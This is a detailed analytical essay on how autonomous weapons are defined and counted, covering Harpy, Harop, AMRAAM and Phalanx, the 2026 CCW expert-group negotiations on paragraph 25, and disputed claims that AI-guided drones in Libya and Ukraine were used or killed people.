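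"Autonomous" did not simply replace older words, since Watts and Bode found that early promotional footage for Harpy already described it as "navigating autonomously". The emphasis seems to have moved from how Harpy flies to how it finds a target, and the maker had a commercial reason to go along with this. None of the labels above is "artificial intelligence". "Fire-and-forget" stayed in use throughout, but it covers both AMRAAM and Harpy, so a reader learns from it only that the crew's work ends at launch. Governments in Geneva were still arguing in 2026 about which fire-and-forget weapons their text should cover.

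### Harop: adding an operator and a camera

The makers of Harpy soon wanted to put a person back into the process. Flight International reported plans for a version with a camera and a data link, which a ground station or an aircraft could direct to the most important targets. The camera would help with radars that had been switched off and so gave no signal to follow. This work led to Harop, sometimes called Harpy 2, which IAI unveiled in 2009.

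Harop flies by itself to a holding area and circles. An operator then sends it to the target area, watches the video, selects a target and orders the attack. Harop tracks the target and dives into it, and the operator can call off the dive until a few seconds before impact. Watts and Bode give Harop and Harpy the same range and endurance, so the two weapons are close on two of the three measures. Harop's camera lets it attack a far wider range of targets than Harpy can, including vehicles and buildings, so it would be a much more worrying autonomous weapon without the operator.

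Descriptions of Harop don't always mention its human operator. Watts and Bode quote analysts who say it can find and strike targets entirely by itself, for instance by following a radar's emissions to their source. IAI presents it as a weapon with a person in the loop. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that it had both modes, with the autonomous one apparently kept for attacks on air defences. Carneal's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons 101*, an explainer for the American think tank Third Way, lists both Harpy and Harop as lethal autonomous weapons without mentioning Harop's two modes.

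In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harops against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh. The Harops hit six targets, including a bus carrying volunteers, and an Armenian official said seven people on the bus died. Azerbaijan's forces reportedly used the Harop's human-in-the-loop mode. If so, an operator watched the bus on a screen and chose it as a target, and the attack was no more autonomous than one with an ordinary guided missile.

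A smaller relative, Mini Harpy, combines the radar seeker with cameras. IAI offers a choice between keeping a person in the loop and fully autonomous operation, and lists a range of 100 km and at least 80 minutes of flight. According to Watts and Bode's sources, it attacks radars by itself, while a person approves attacks on anything that isn't transmitting. But IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types". Taken literally, this would be a major change, because a target profile that includes everything is much harder to justify over a wide area than one that includes only radars. It may also be loose sales language, and we can't tell from a brochure.

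### Gubrud's objection and the reply

Gubrud thinks the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons hides what missiles like LRASM do. His argument starts from the wording of the 2012 American directive, which was still current in 2015. The directive let an operator select the target before a semi-autonomous weapon began to search, but did not specify whether the operator had to identify that target by name, type, location or behaviour.

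Suppose a commander selects an enemy cruiser and launches a missile to find it. When the missile approaches an unknown ship, its sensors detect radar echoes and heat, which vary with the angle, the weather and enemy countermeasures. Its computer uses these signals to score how well the ship matches the target, and the missile attacks if the score is above a threshold. The threshold can't be 100 percent, because then the missile would never attack anything. Gubrud argues that the machine is therefore deciding at that moment whether to kill the people on this ship. The commander chose a cruiser in the abstract, and the missile can only aim at what its sensors detect. He adds that if a human nominating the target were enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous, even the Terminator might qualify.

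He proposes "autonomy without mystery," under which a weapon is autonomous if it completes an attack without further human intervention, whether or not it does what its user wanted. He accepts that this makes many homing missiles autonomous. In 2015, LRASM had to go through the Pentagon's senior review only if it was labeled autonomous.

Scharre, a principal author of the directive, and Horowitz had been arguing with him about this for some time. In Politico (2014) they accused some activists of blurring the line between "killer robots" and "smart weapons". Their 2015 paper makes the argument more carefully. A homing missile has little fuel and a narrow view, so it will almost certainly miss unless the pilot already knows of a target in front of it. If only one enemy aircraft is in view when the seeker switches on, the pilot has chosen that aircraft, even though the seeker still has to find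 it. Scharre and Horowitz therefore defined a semi-autonomous weapon by what "a human has decided". They also suggested dropping the disputed word and calling the two categories "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" weapons.

They also pointed out that under Gubrud's definition, autonomous weapons would be more than 70 years old, and the whole debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". This is the weaker part of their case, because an old category can still gain dangerous new members. Gubrud answered that the fuss is about the future, and that a treaty could list the older weapons as permitted while banning missiles that hunt for targets as LRASM does.

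The argument about the seeker's view is much better, but it depends on what the particular commander knows, and it gets weaker as the flight gets longer. It holds for Hellfire and usually for AMRAAM. It doesn't hold for a missile that searches 2,400 km² of sea, which is presumably why Scharre and Horowitz put the Tomahawk in the other category. For LRASM, the argument has to rest on the software's ability to recognise the chosen ship, and Gubrud is right that the machine makes this judgement without help. Whether that amounts to "selecting" depends on whether one thinks the commander has already chosen the target, even if the software sometimes identifies the wrong ship.

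Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, places the human role even earlier. He imagines an air-to-air missile with AI targeting that nobody can overrule after launch. As with AMRAAM today, a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has fired the missile, but the seeker is "now smarter". He thinks this satisfies the American requirement of human judgement. But a commander also authorises Harpy and an operator also launches it, so the standard helps decide who is responsible for an attack but not who picked the target.

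A more revealing question is what the weapon does if the chosen target isn't there. A Hellfire that finds no tank hits the ground. The old Tomahawk would have kept searching and might have found a different ship. Harpy's crew never chose a particular radar, so it has no chosen target that could be absent. For LRASM and Brimstone, the answer depends on thresholds and search limits that the manufacturers and armed forces keep secret.

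## The 2026 United Nations text and the older weapons it covers

In 2026 the governments in the CCW expert group in Geneva had to decide whether a missile that homes in by itself on a target a person has chosen is an autonomous weapon. Their answer is in paragraph 25 of the final report the group adopted on 4 September (document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, listed in UNODA 2026).

Paragraph 25 is a "working characterization", a description of the subject that doesn't commit anyone to a legal definition. The opening covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Sub-paragraph (a) covers who determines the target, (b) covers lethality, and (c) lets governments add or remove types of weapon later.

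Delegates argued about the paragraph for much of 31 August. The transcripts in *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026) show what each of them wanted. The transcripts are machine-generated and unofficial, so they are a better guide to positions than to exact wording.

### How the drafts changed

*Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reported that in September 2025 the group was still divided over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage". The longer list makes the category smaller, because a weapon then has to perform all three tasks by itself. For example, if a crew marks five objects on a radar screen as hostile, and the computer decides which to shoot first and fires, the computer selects and engages but does not identify, so the longer list excludes the weapon. Norway's delegate later said that accepting the longer list had been a big concession.

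The December 2025 draft by the expert group (CCW GGE on LAWS) had all three verbs. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes two other changes. The drafters dropped a definition of "lethal" and added the rule that a weapon stays in the category even if an operator has set the parameters of its target.

Read literally, this draft covered many older missiles. It did not exempt air-to-air missiles such as AMRAAM, even when the pilot had already chosen the target aircraft.

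The Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, suggested an exemption in March 2026. According to Pakistan, it applied when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack chose the specific target or targets. The June draft extended the exemption to a "specific target or group of targets". It also kept a longer version of the parameters rule, under which designing or programming a weapon, or determining a set of potential targets or their characteristics, was not enough to take the weapon out of the category.

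Sub-paragraph (a) of the June draft therefore contained two rules. The parameters rule keeps a weapon in the category when people have only described what it should attack, and the exemption removes it when they have picked the target. The only change In den Bosch proposed to the paragraph in August was to write "specific group of targets", so that nobody would think "specific" applied only to single targets. He considered the change stylistic, but it took up a large part of the debate.

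The drafters also had to decide when separate pieces of equipment count as one weapon. The June draft, quoted in *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026), described weapons and "functionally integrated technological components". Russia wanted the text to cover systems whose sensors, command posts and launchers are separate units. Israel feared that the phrase would bring in data sources outside the weapon. In den Bosch replaced it with components "that operate together", which Russia and Britain could accept. The wording matters for older air defence systems such as the Patriot, whose batteries have their radar, control station and launchers in different places.

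### The argument over old missiles

China had asked the group to leave out weapons that have long existed. Its delegate objected most to the parameters rule and proposed deleting it, because he found it so vague that it might cover missiles used with human involvement. Without the rule, a government could say that loading a missile with a description of a tank counts as choosing the target, which would leave very few weapons in the category. In den Bosch warned that removing either half of sub-paragraph (a) would wreck the text.

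Czechia was worried about defensive weapons that have very little time to react. It named air and missile defence and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle. Its delegate argued that the group should look at both the technology and how crew and machine divide the work in a given situation.

Pakistan and the ICRC had the opposite worry. The ICRC feared that somebody could read "group of targets" as a class, such as tanks in general. A weapon sent to hunt for tanks would then fall outside the text even though it picked every tank itself. Pakistan's delegate said this could easily happen because, in practice, soldiers define groups of targets by their characteristics. If a group defined that way counts as specific, the exemption cancels the parameters rule. He most wanted the text to cover weapons sent against a category of objects, over a wide area and for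 a long time, which is close to a description of Harpy.

The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets" instead, and Austria, Bangladesh, Norway and Switzerland were among those that preferred it. In den Bosch replied that this would make every member of the group an individual target, so the word "group" would add nothing. The choice affects weapons already in service, such as the CBU-105 bomb, which scatters its munitions over a group of vehicles. The bomb falls outside the text if a person only has to pick the group, but probably inside it if a person has to pick each vehicle.

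Brazil's delegate understood that the exemption was meant to cover fire-and-forget weapons, which have existed for a long time. He accepted this because such weapons fly for a short time and their operators have a fair idea of what they will find. But the same words would also exempt a loitering munition that searches for its one assigned target for hours or days while the situation around it changes. He proposed that people should also have to determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland's delegate supported this and said that an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer and farther the weapon travels.

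In the afternoon, In den Bosch showed a revised paragraph that included part of Brazil's idea. A weapon would fall outside the category only if people determined both the target and "the moment of engagement". The United Nations transcript of that session shows that several governments immediately noticed how the phrase would affect weapons they already owned.

Singapore's delegate said that nobody who fires a missile or torpedo at a moving target can fix the exact moment it will hit. Britain made the same point about mines, loitering munitions and precision-guided weapons. Türkiye observed that the test now had two parts, so a fire-and-forget missile excluded from the category by the first part could be included by the second. Read strictly, the phrase would have classed the German Wren torpedo of 1943 as a lethal autonomous weapon system, because the captain chose the ship but not the exact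 moment the torpedo reached it.

Pakistan called the same phrase the most important improvement in the text and wanted confirmation that both parts had to be met. Britain suggested replacing "moment" with "circumstances", and Brazil, France and Ukraine preferred that wording. South Korea doubted that anyone can determine the precise circumstances of an attack on a moving battlefield and wanted "anticipated" or "general" circumstances.

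The age of the software was not a direct factor in these tests. Chile had noted that the text is not restricted to systems with AI, and Bulgaria welcomed that it does not depend on a particular technology. So a government that wants to exclude an old missile has to show that a person picked the target.

### The argument over lethality

The United States, Russia and India wanted the opening of the paragraph to mention lethality. The United States and India asked for "with lethal force". Russia asked for "causing death to a person", and argued that without it the group would be discussing damage to infrastructure, which was outside its mandate. China went further and proposed a system "designed primarily to cause death to persons". It feared that the text would otherwise include devices that mark targets or light up a battlefield, because these can kill somebody by accident.

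Norway's delegate objected to defining the category by deaths, because nobody could then tell whether a weapon belongs in it until after it has been fired. The delegate also objected to defining it by design, because the text would then cover only weapons made to kill people, and designers' intentions are hard to prove. In den Bosch gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved to be a very effective anti-tank weapon.

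In den Bosch added "with lethal force" to the afternoon text. Panama's delegate asked what the phrase meant, and whether a weapon that takes off a civilian's limb without killing her would fall outside the category. In den Bosch told Panama that he needed the phrase to get consensus, and that under sub-paragraph (b) a weapon stays in the category even if it only injures people or damages objects. He took the meaning of "lethal force" from criminal law, where it is force that a reasonable person would expect to cause death or serious injury.

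Brazil suggested "physical force" as a replacement, and Switzerland suggested just "force". Pakistan could accept "lethal force" if it described what the system can do rather than what happens in a particular attack.

### The Chair's reading of 4 September

According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a revised report that day and asked delegations to leave paragraph 25 alone because it might still change. On the last day, before the group adopted the paragraph, he read into the record how it was to be understood. He also proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline without changing the official date. Human Rights Watch reports that the session actually ended in the early hours of 5 September.

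According to the United Nations transcript, he made three main points. The most important for older weapons is that the paragraph depends on what a system can do. The words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement, by which he presumably meant lethal force. A system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter, and he noted that the group had considered proposals to use such criteria and had not adopted them.

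He also asked governments to read the opening together with sub-paragraph (b). On that reading, a system with the capability stays in the category whatever effect its use has.

In response to Pakistan and the ICRC, he explained that "specific group of targets" means a group that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a category or class, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the text still covers the system.

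This is very close to the line in the Pentagon's 2023 glossary. The ICRC and Pakistan didn't get the word order they wanted, but the explanation met most of their requests. It also let the United States keep classifying a missile fired at an identified formation as semi-autonomous.

A recorded understanding is weaker than words in the text, because a government can later say that it understood the matter differently. But nobody disputed In den Bosch's reading when he invited comments. Türkiye, the only delegation to speak, listed reservations about the rest of the report, including one on sharing source code. On paragraph 25, it said only that the characterization was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings.

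In den Bosch explained the exemption only in terms of who had determined the target. His statement did not mention time or circumstances, so it did not address Brazil's worry about long searches.

### Four older weapons under the paragraph

Phalanx in automatic mode is in the category even though a sailor can stop it, because the gun can do the job without her. The crew has determined only a range of speeds and a kind of course, which is a class of target, so the parameters rule applies. The bullets can kill, and under sub-paragraph (b) it does not matter that they usually hit unmanned missiles. An attack falls outside the category when a sailor identifies a speedboat on the screen and orders the gun to fire at it.

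The AMRAAM missile is arguably capable of all three tasks, since its seeker will detect and follow anything that fits its target profile. But a pilot who fires it in the usual way, at one chosen aircraft, has determined a specific target, so the exemption applies. A pilot who fires it toward a patch of sky, hoping an enemy aircraft will be there, has determined only a class of target, so that shot belongs in the category.

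The text covers the Brimstone missile when the crew gives it only an area and a type of vehicle, but not when it follows a laser spot on one vehicle. A salvo at a column of tanks that the crew has seen is harder to classify, because the missiles divide the tanks among themselves and nobody knows in advance which missile will hit which vehicle. Under In den Bosch's reading, the column is a specific group, so the text does not cover the salvo.

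If the crew launching a Harpy doesn't know which radars are in the patrol area, it has determined only a class of target, and the text clearly covers the weapon. If the crew sends the Harpy after one radar it has already located, the text doesn't cover the weapon, even though the Harpy may circle for hours until that radar starts transmitting. Brazil pointed out this kind of gap.

The table compares the test as In den Bosch explained it with the stricter version he had put on the screen on 31 August.

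| Weapon and use | What people determine | If only the target counts | If the exact moment counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Speeds and courses | In | In |
| Phalanx, at a speedboat a sailor picked | One boat, and when to fire | Out | Out |
| AMRAAM, at an aircraft the pilot picked | One aircraft | Out | In |
| Brimstone, following a laser spot | One vehicle | Out | In |
| Brimstone, searching an area | A type of vehicle | In | In |
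| Harpy, over a patrol area | A library of radars | In | In |
| Harpy, at one known radar | One radar | Out | In |

Three of the seven uses are in the category in one column and six in the other because of a single phrase that was on the screen for an afternoon. Britain's "circumstances" would probably have had a smaller effect. It might have added only the Harpy sent after a known radar, since a pilot or a laser operator has a good idea of the circumstances of an attack that takes seconds or a minute or two.

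The table also shows that the paragraph classifies weapons by what they can do but exempts them based on what people did before a particular attack. Three of the four weapons can therefore be covered in one attack and exempt in another. AMRAAM can also be covered if a pilot fires it without a target in mind.

### What a lethality requirement would have removed

China's wording would have removed all four weapons from the category, because engineers designed Phalanx to stop missiles, Harpy to destroy radars, AMRAAM to bring down aircraft and Brimstone to knock out vehicles. Governments could easily have used the word "primarily" to answer the objection that anyone who designs a missile to shoot down fighters expects pilots to die. Only weapons built to attack people, such as border sentry guns, would clearly have stayed in the category, and most older autonomous weapons would have dropped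 out.

Russia's proposed wording, "causing death to a person", would have covered weapons less predictably. It would have excluded Phalanx whenever it shot at an uncrewed missile, which is its main use. A Harpy that killed a radar crew would be covered, while an identical one that hit an unattended antenna might not be. Russia later offered "lethal consequences" or "lethal impact" and explained that the potential to kill would be enough, which brought its proposal much closer to the wording of the United States and India.

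As long as "with lethal force" describes a capability, it removes almost nothing from the list of older weapons, because all four can kill. The phrase would mainly exclude systems that jam or dazzle, and it is hard to think of an older weapon in the usual lists whose inclusion depends on it. The long argument about lethality therefore mattered for counting only because China's and Russia's versions failed.

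### The November mandate

In den Bosch presented the group's two recommendations for the November Review Conference at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. The group recommended that governments endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue.

By then the text had become weaker elsewhere. Human Rights Watch lists deletions, including references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to whether a system is predictable and explainable. It attributes changes of this kind to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Austria's delegate complained at the September meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and argued that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing. Russia's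 delegate said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion.

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument. Of these, 70 are parties to the CCW, or about 55 percent of its parties, which is enough to win a vote but not to reach a consensus. As the conference opened on 16 November, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia looked set to resist, and both countries did resist.

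The parties instead agreed on a two-year mandate to elaborate an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. Sub-paragraph (c) stays open during that time, and governments that want close-in guns and other air defences left out can use it to ask for an exclusion. Widening the characterization will be harder than narrowing it, as Norway's delegate warned in August, and the powerful owners of the fire-and-forget missiles that the exemption took out in June would object to their return.

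## What counts as using an autonomous weapon

Under the 2026 text, the same missile can be in the category for one attack and outside it for the next, so anyone who applies that text has to count attacks. Most reports that an army has "used" an autonomous weapon are looser. The word can refer to any of five events:

- fielding, when an armed force has the weapon with its units;
- activation, when a crew switches it on and it is ready to fire;
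- selection of the autonomous mode, the setting in which the weapon picks targets by itself;
- an unchosen strike, when the weapon attacks something that no person picked;
- harm, when the weapon injures or kills somebody.

Different definitions of "use" give very different counts for C-RAM, the gun that protected American bases in Iraq. By 2008 the army had more than 20 of them in the region, and the manufacturer credited them with defeating 105 attacks. If "use" means fielding, the count is more than 20. If it means strikes that no person chose, the count may be zero, because doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement. Someone who thinks a soldier with a few seconds to press a button hasn't really made a choice would count 105.

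A list of deaths can include strikes that people ordered and omit autonomous ones. The crew of the cruiser Vincennes killed 290 people on their captain's order, while the Phalanx gun on the frigate Jarrett made a strike that no one chose and that hurt no one.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim of a "first use" of an autonomous weapon comes from two sentences in a 548-page March 2021 report to the UN Security Council by its Panel of Experts on Libya. The report describes how forces of the Government of National Accord used Turkish weapons to drive Khalifa Haftar's troops away from Tripoli in spring 2020. One of these weapons was the Kargu-2, a quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM.

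The passage is in paragraph 63, which Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces for law students. The Panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", a group in which it put the Kargu-2, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops, as had other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

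The Panel did not write that a Kargu-2 had picked a target by itself. Its use of "or" leaves unclear which weapon hit which target, and "remotely engaged" suggests that a person was involved from a distance. The sentence about programming describes how somebody had set the drones up, not a strike.

It also did not report that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone. The next paragraph does mention "significant casualties", but the word "these" in that sentence refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence vehicles, which are discussed in the sentence before. The Verge, in a generally careful article that Rešlová also reproduces, took the casualties to be among Haftar's forces as a whole. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) called the episode a "possible use".

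News outlets picked up the story about two months after the Panel published its report. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) and Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) both acknowledged that it was unclear whether any soldiers had died, but many readers probably remember only the headlines.

STM denied the claim. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. This seems to conflict with STM's marketing, which advertised onboard machine learning for use against vehicles and people, and KPBS (2021) described the drone as working both autonomously and manually. The statements are compatible if "autonomously" meant that the drone flies and follows a target by itself, which is how missile engineers often use the word. Otherwise,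 either the marketing or the denial was wrong.

Two specialists who spoke to The Verge read the Panel's text differently. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies unconventional weapons, thought it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could work that way but "we don't necessarily know if it was" doing so. He also noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute a death to any one weapon. McDonald's reading is better supported. The text supports the claim that the weapon was fielded and activated. The Panel also asserts something close to an autonomous mode, but doesn't show its evidence in that passage. The text doesn't establish that the weapon struck a target no human had chosen, or that it harmed anyone.

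### Why older weapons did not hold the title

If the Kargu-2 drone chose its own targets, as headlines suggested, it was far from the first weapon to do so. The Fido and Wren torpedoes were homing in on vessels in 1943. In 1991, a gun on the USS Jarrett fired at a target that no person had selected, and in 2003 a Patriot missile in automatic mode killed an American pilot. If landmines count, as the ICRC's broad definition allows, the first death from an autonomous weapon occurred in the nineteenth century at the latest.

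In Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, Kallenborn described autonomous weapons "incorporating artificial intelligence" as "potentially new". So the full claim was something like "first autonomous weapon to use AI against people", but most headlines left out the AI qualifier.

The qualifier is sensible. Kallenborn argued that Harpy responds to radar signals, and a child walking down the street doesn't carry a powerful radar, but image recognition could mistake the child for a soldier. The older weapons each lacked some part of this. A captain aimed the Wren at a ship, Phalanx mainly shoots at missiles, and the Patriot shooting was recorded as a friendly-fire accident. The kind of target and the presence of a crew seem to have disqualified them, rather than any doubt that the machines could select targets.

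McDonald's second explanation was that the line between automated and autonomous "has shifted over the decades". In August 2021, a couple of months after the headlines, the ICRC told the Geneva talks that autonomous weapons were already in use, mostly against military objects, for short periods and under close supervision. The ICRC therefore considered the question of a first use long settled.

### Terminal guidance, step by step

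Small drones steered by video made the question urgent in Ukraine, because radio jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew such drones until early 2025, complained about this, as Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) recounts. Terminal guidance is the usual remedy. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) gives the Ukrainian defence ministry's account of how it works in drones that fly up to 200 km behind the front:

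1. Before launch, planning software suggests a route that avoids known radars and jammers.
2. An operator flies the drone to a designated area.
3. The onboard computer takes over. It compares roads and rivers in the camera's view with stored satellite images, so it can navigate without GPS.
4. The software searches the video for shapes it has learned to recognise, such as a type of vehicle, and puts a tracking marker on a match.
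5. It steers the drone into a dive and keeps correcting the course.

Russian crews have started painting zebra stripes on vehicles to disrupt the fourth step. The ministry says the software can tell decoys from real equipment by shape, texture and heat.

Whether the strike belongs in a count also depends on the fourth step. With the Auterion kits, a person normally marks the target on the screen and the software only follows it. In the ministry's account, software marks the target. People call both terminal guidance.

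A person may still have chosen the target when a drone's software designates it automatically. *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026) gives the ministry's example of an air-defence position, where the software finds the launcher or radar and "automatically designates the target". If a commander picked that position, the case resembles that of the officer who sends a weapon after one formation of tanks. But the software chooses the target when the commander picks only a stretch of road and the drone dives at whichever lorry comes along.

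A third arrangement lies in between. A man quoted in Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report on the Ukrainian army's use of AI describes software that spots a target from a kilometre away and puts a little square around it before the pilot has noticed anything. If the pilot accepts the square, he approves a target the software found.

### Drones that search by themselves

In 2023 Saker was advertising a drone that picked its own targets, but most analysts remained doubtful for the next two years. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine learning that still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew the same conclusion from more than a dozen interviews, but defined a fully autonomous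 weapon as one that navigates, detects, selects and strikes "all in one package". One interviewee, a drone developer, said both sides already had the capability but weren't using it widely.

That position is now hard to defend. The Hornet, a Ukrainian-operated drone with a range of more than 200 km, has an optical system for the "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", according to Janes (2026). Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) quotes an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War as saying that the drone's guidance lets it "independently select its target", but also describes the drone as only partially guided by AI.

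Kohanets, in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*, describes intercepted video of automatic lock-on in a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, the Molniya. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, using single-board computers that cost about $100. It isn't clear whether the drones in the Kyiv attack were among them.

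TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv* quotes an expert who said that such a drone stores an image of the object it has to find. This may be less autonomous than it sounds, because the image could show one particular building that a person has already chosen, as with LRASM. If it shows a typical fuel tank instead, the image is a target profile.

### Later claims of a first

In September 2025, Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) described the use of a small drone swarm in combat as a first. The headline's "when and how" does not include the choice of target. Euromaidan Press reports over a hundred missions with Swarmer's software, which lets a group of drones decide which of them strikes first. If a person has given the group its target, this is the kind of coordination that Brimstone missiles already had.

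The claim from Chasiv Yar, a town near Bakhmut, is stronger. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that in a one-off test in 2024, ten Ukrainian quadcopters flew toward the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. The account came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him telling New Scientist, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If he is right, all five events occurred. But he sells this technology, and nobody has published video or wreckage to support his account.

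Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) kept the words "if confirmed" two months later. But *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, described the test as "the first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. A label on the entry says that AI generated the text.

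The best-documented case is a Russian Molniya drone that exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials and on experts who examined the wreckage. They believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that its software was then meant to pick an object there, such as a propane tank.

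The Insider adds that the drone never reached a tank because it failed to get around a building. The software was therefore not searching for the three people who died, and it may be more accurate to call the strike an autonomous miss. Russia could also argue that a person had chosen the specific target, the station. But the drone had no antenna, so nobody could have stopped it when people came into view. The case for counting the strike seems weaker to me on selection than on supervision, though campaigners plainly have this sort of attack in mind.

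Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts consider these the first deaths Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. This is compatible with the claim about Chasiv Yar because the dead there were Russian.

The table takes each account at face value and asks which of the five events occurred.

| Case | Fielded | Activated | Autonomous mode | Unchosen strike | Harm by the weapon |
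|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on the Stark, 1987 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Aegis on the Vincennes, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Phalanx on the Jarrett, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
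| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 4 to 6 | 3 to 5 | 4 to 5 |

Only two of the seven cases clearly combine an unchosen strike with harm, and one of those depends on Kokhanovskyy's word.

### Figures from Ukraine and who supplies them

Ukraine publishes many figures on military AI, but almost none of them measure its use of autonomous weapons. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision, that more than 200 companies make AI-enabled drones, and that the state marketplace Brave1 offers 46 AI products. The ministry wants all frontline drones to have such features. But the 46 products include optical stabilisation, which steadies a picture and doesn't select targets. ArmyInform's *Smart Weapons* (2026) repeats the ministry's figures, so it isn't an independent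 source for them.

The spending figure is broader still because it includes drones of every kind. *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, covers the first half of 2026, when the total was twice that of a year earlier.

*The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) gives the total up to mid-June, including about 167,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded. The ministry later announced more than a million targets for the year. Units earn points for each verified hit and can exchange them for equipment, so they have good reason to record every one. The ministry sorts the hits by what the drone struck, such as a vehicle or a command post, which doesn't show whether a person or software chose the target. A million hits would include 10,000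 autonomous strikes if software chose the target in one strike out of a hundred, but only 100 if it did so in one out of ten thousand.

The most useful figure is for the Hornet. An unnamed defence source told Janes in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. That could mean more than 5,000 strikes in one summer on targets that no person chose, or very few such strikes if operators usually marked the vehicle or assigned a particular site.

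Most of the available numbers for Russia are Ukrainian estimates. Kryzhanivska cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones used against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours and thinks Russia was using the city to calibrate the drones' guidance. His figure is a count of launches, and the claim about guidance software is his inference.

### Systems that recommend targets

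Some lists also include software that suggests targets to people, such as Lavender in Gaza. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) distinguishes the two, describing the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine and of "military AI more broadly" in Gaza and Iran. For Iran, it links to a March 2026 Bloomberg report on the American military's use of AI to speed up its operations. Press coverage of the Geneva talks has been less careful, naming Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza and Iran together as places where AI-assisted weapons are in use.

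The simplest reason for the mixing is that some compilers are counting AI. The OECD's database covers cases in which an AI system was involved in harm. By that test, Lavender is as good a candidate as the Zaporizhzhia drone, while the Patriot that killed a pilot in 2003 probably doesn't qualify.

There is also a moral argument that an officer who approves a name in twenty seconds has in effect let the machine choose the target. The argument is serious, but anyone who accepts it when counting autonomous weapon use has to apply it to other weapons. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes a Ukrainian interceptor that automated 95 percent of an attack on a Russian Shahed drone and left one click to a person. That click is probably no more deliberate than the officer's approval, so this attack would count as autonomous too.

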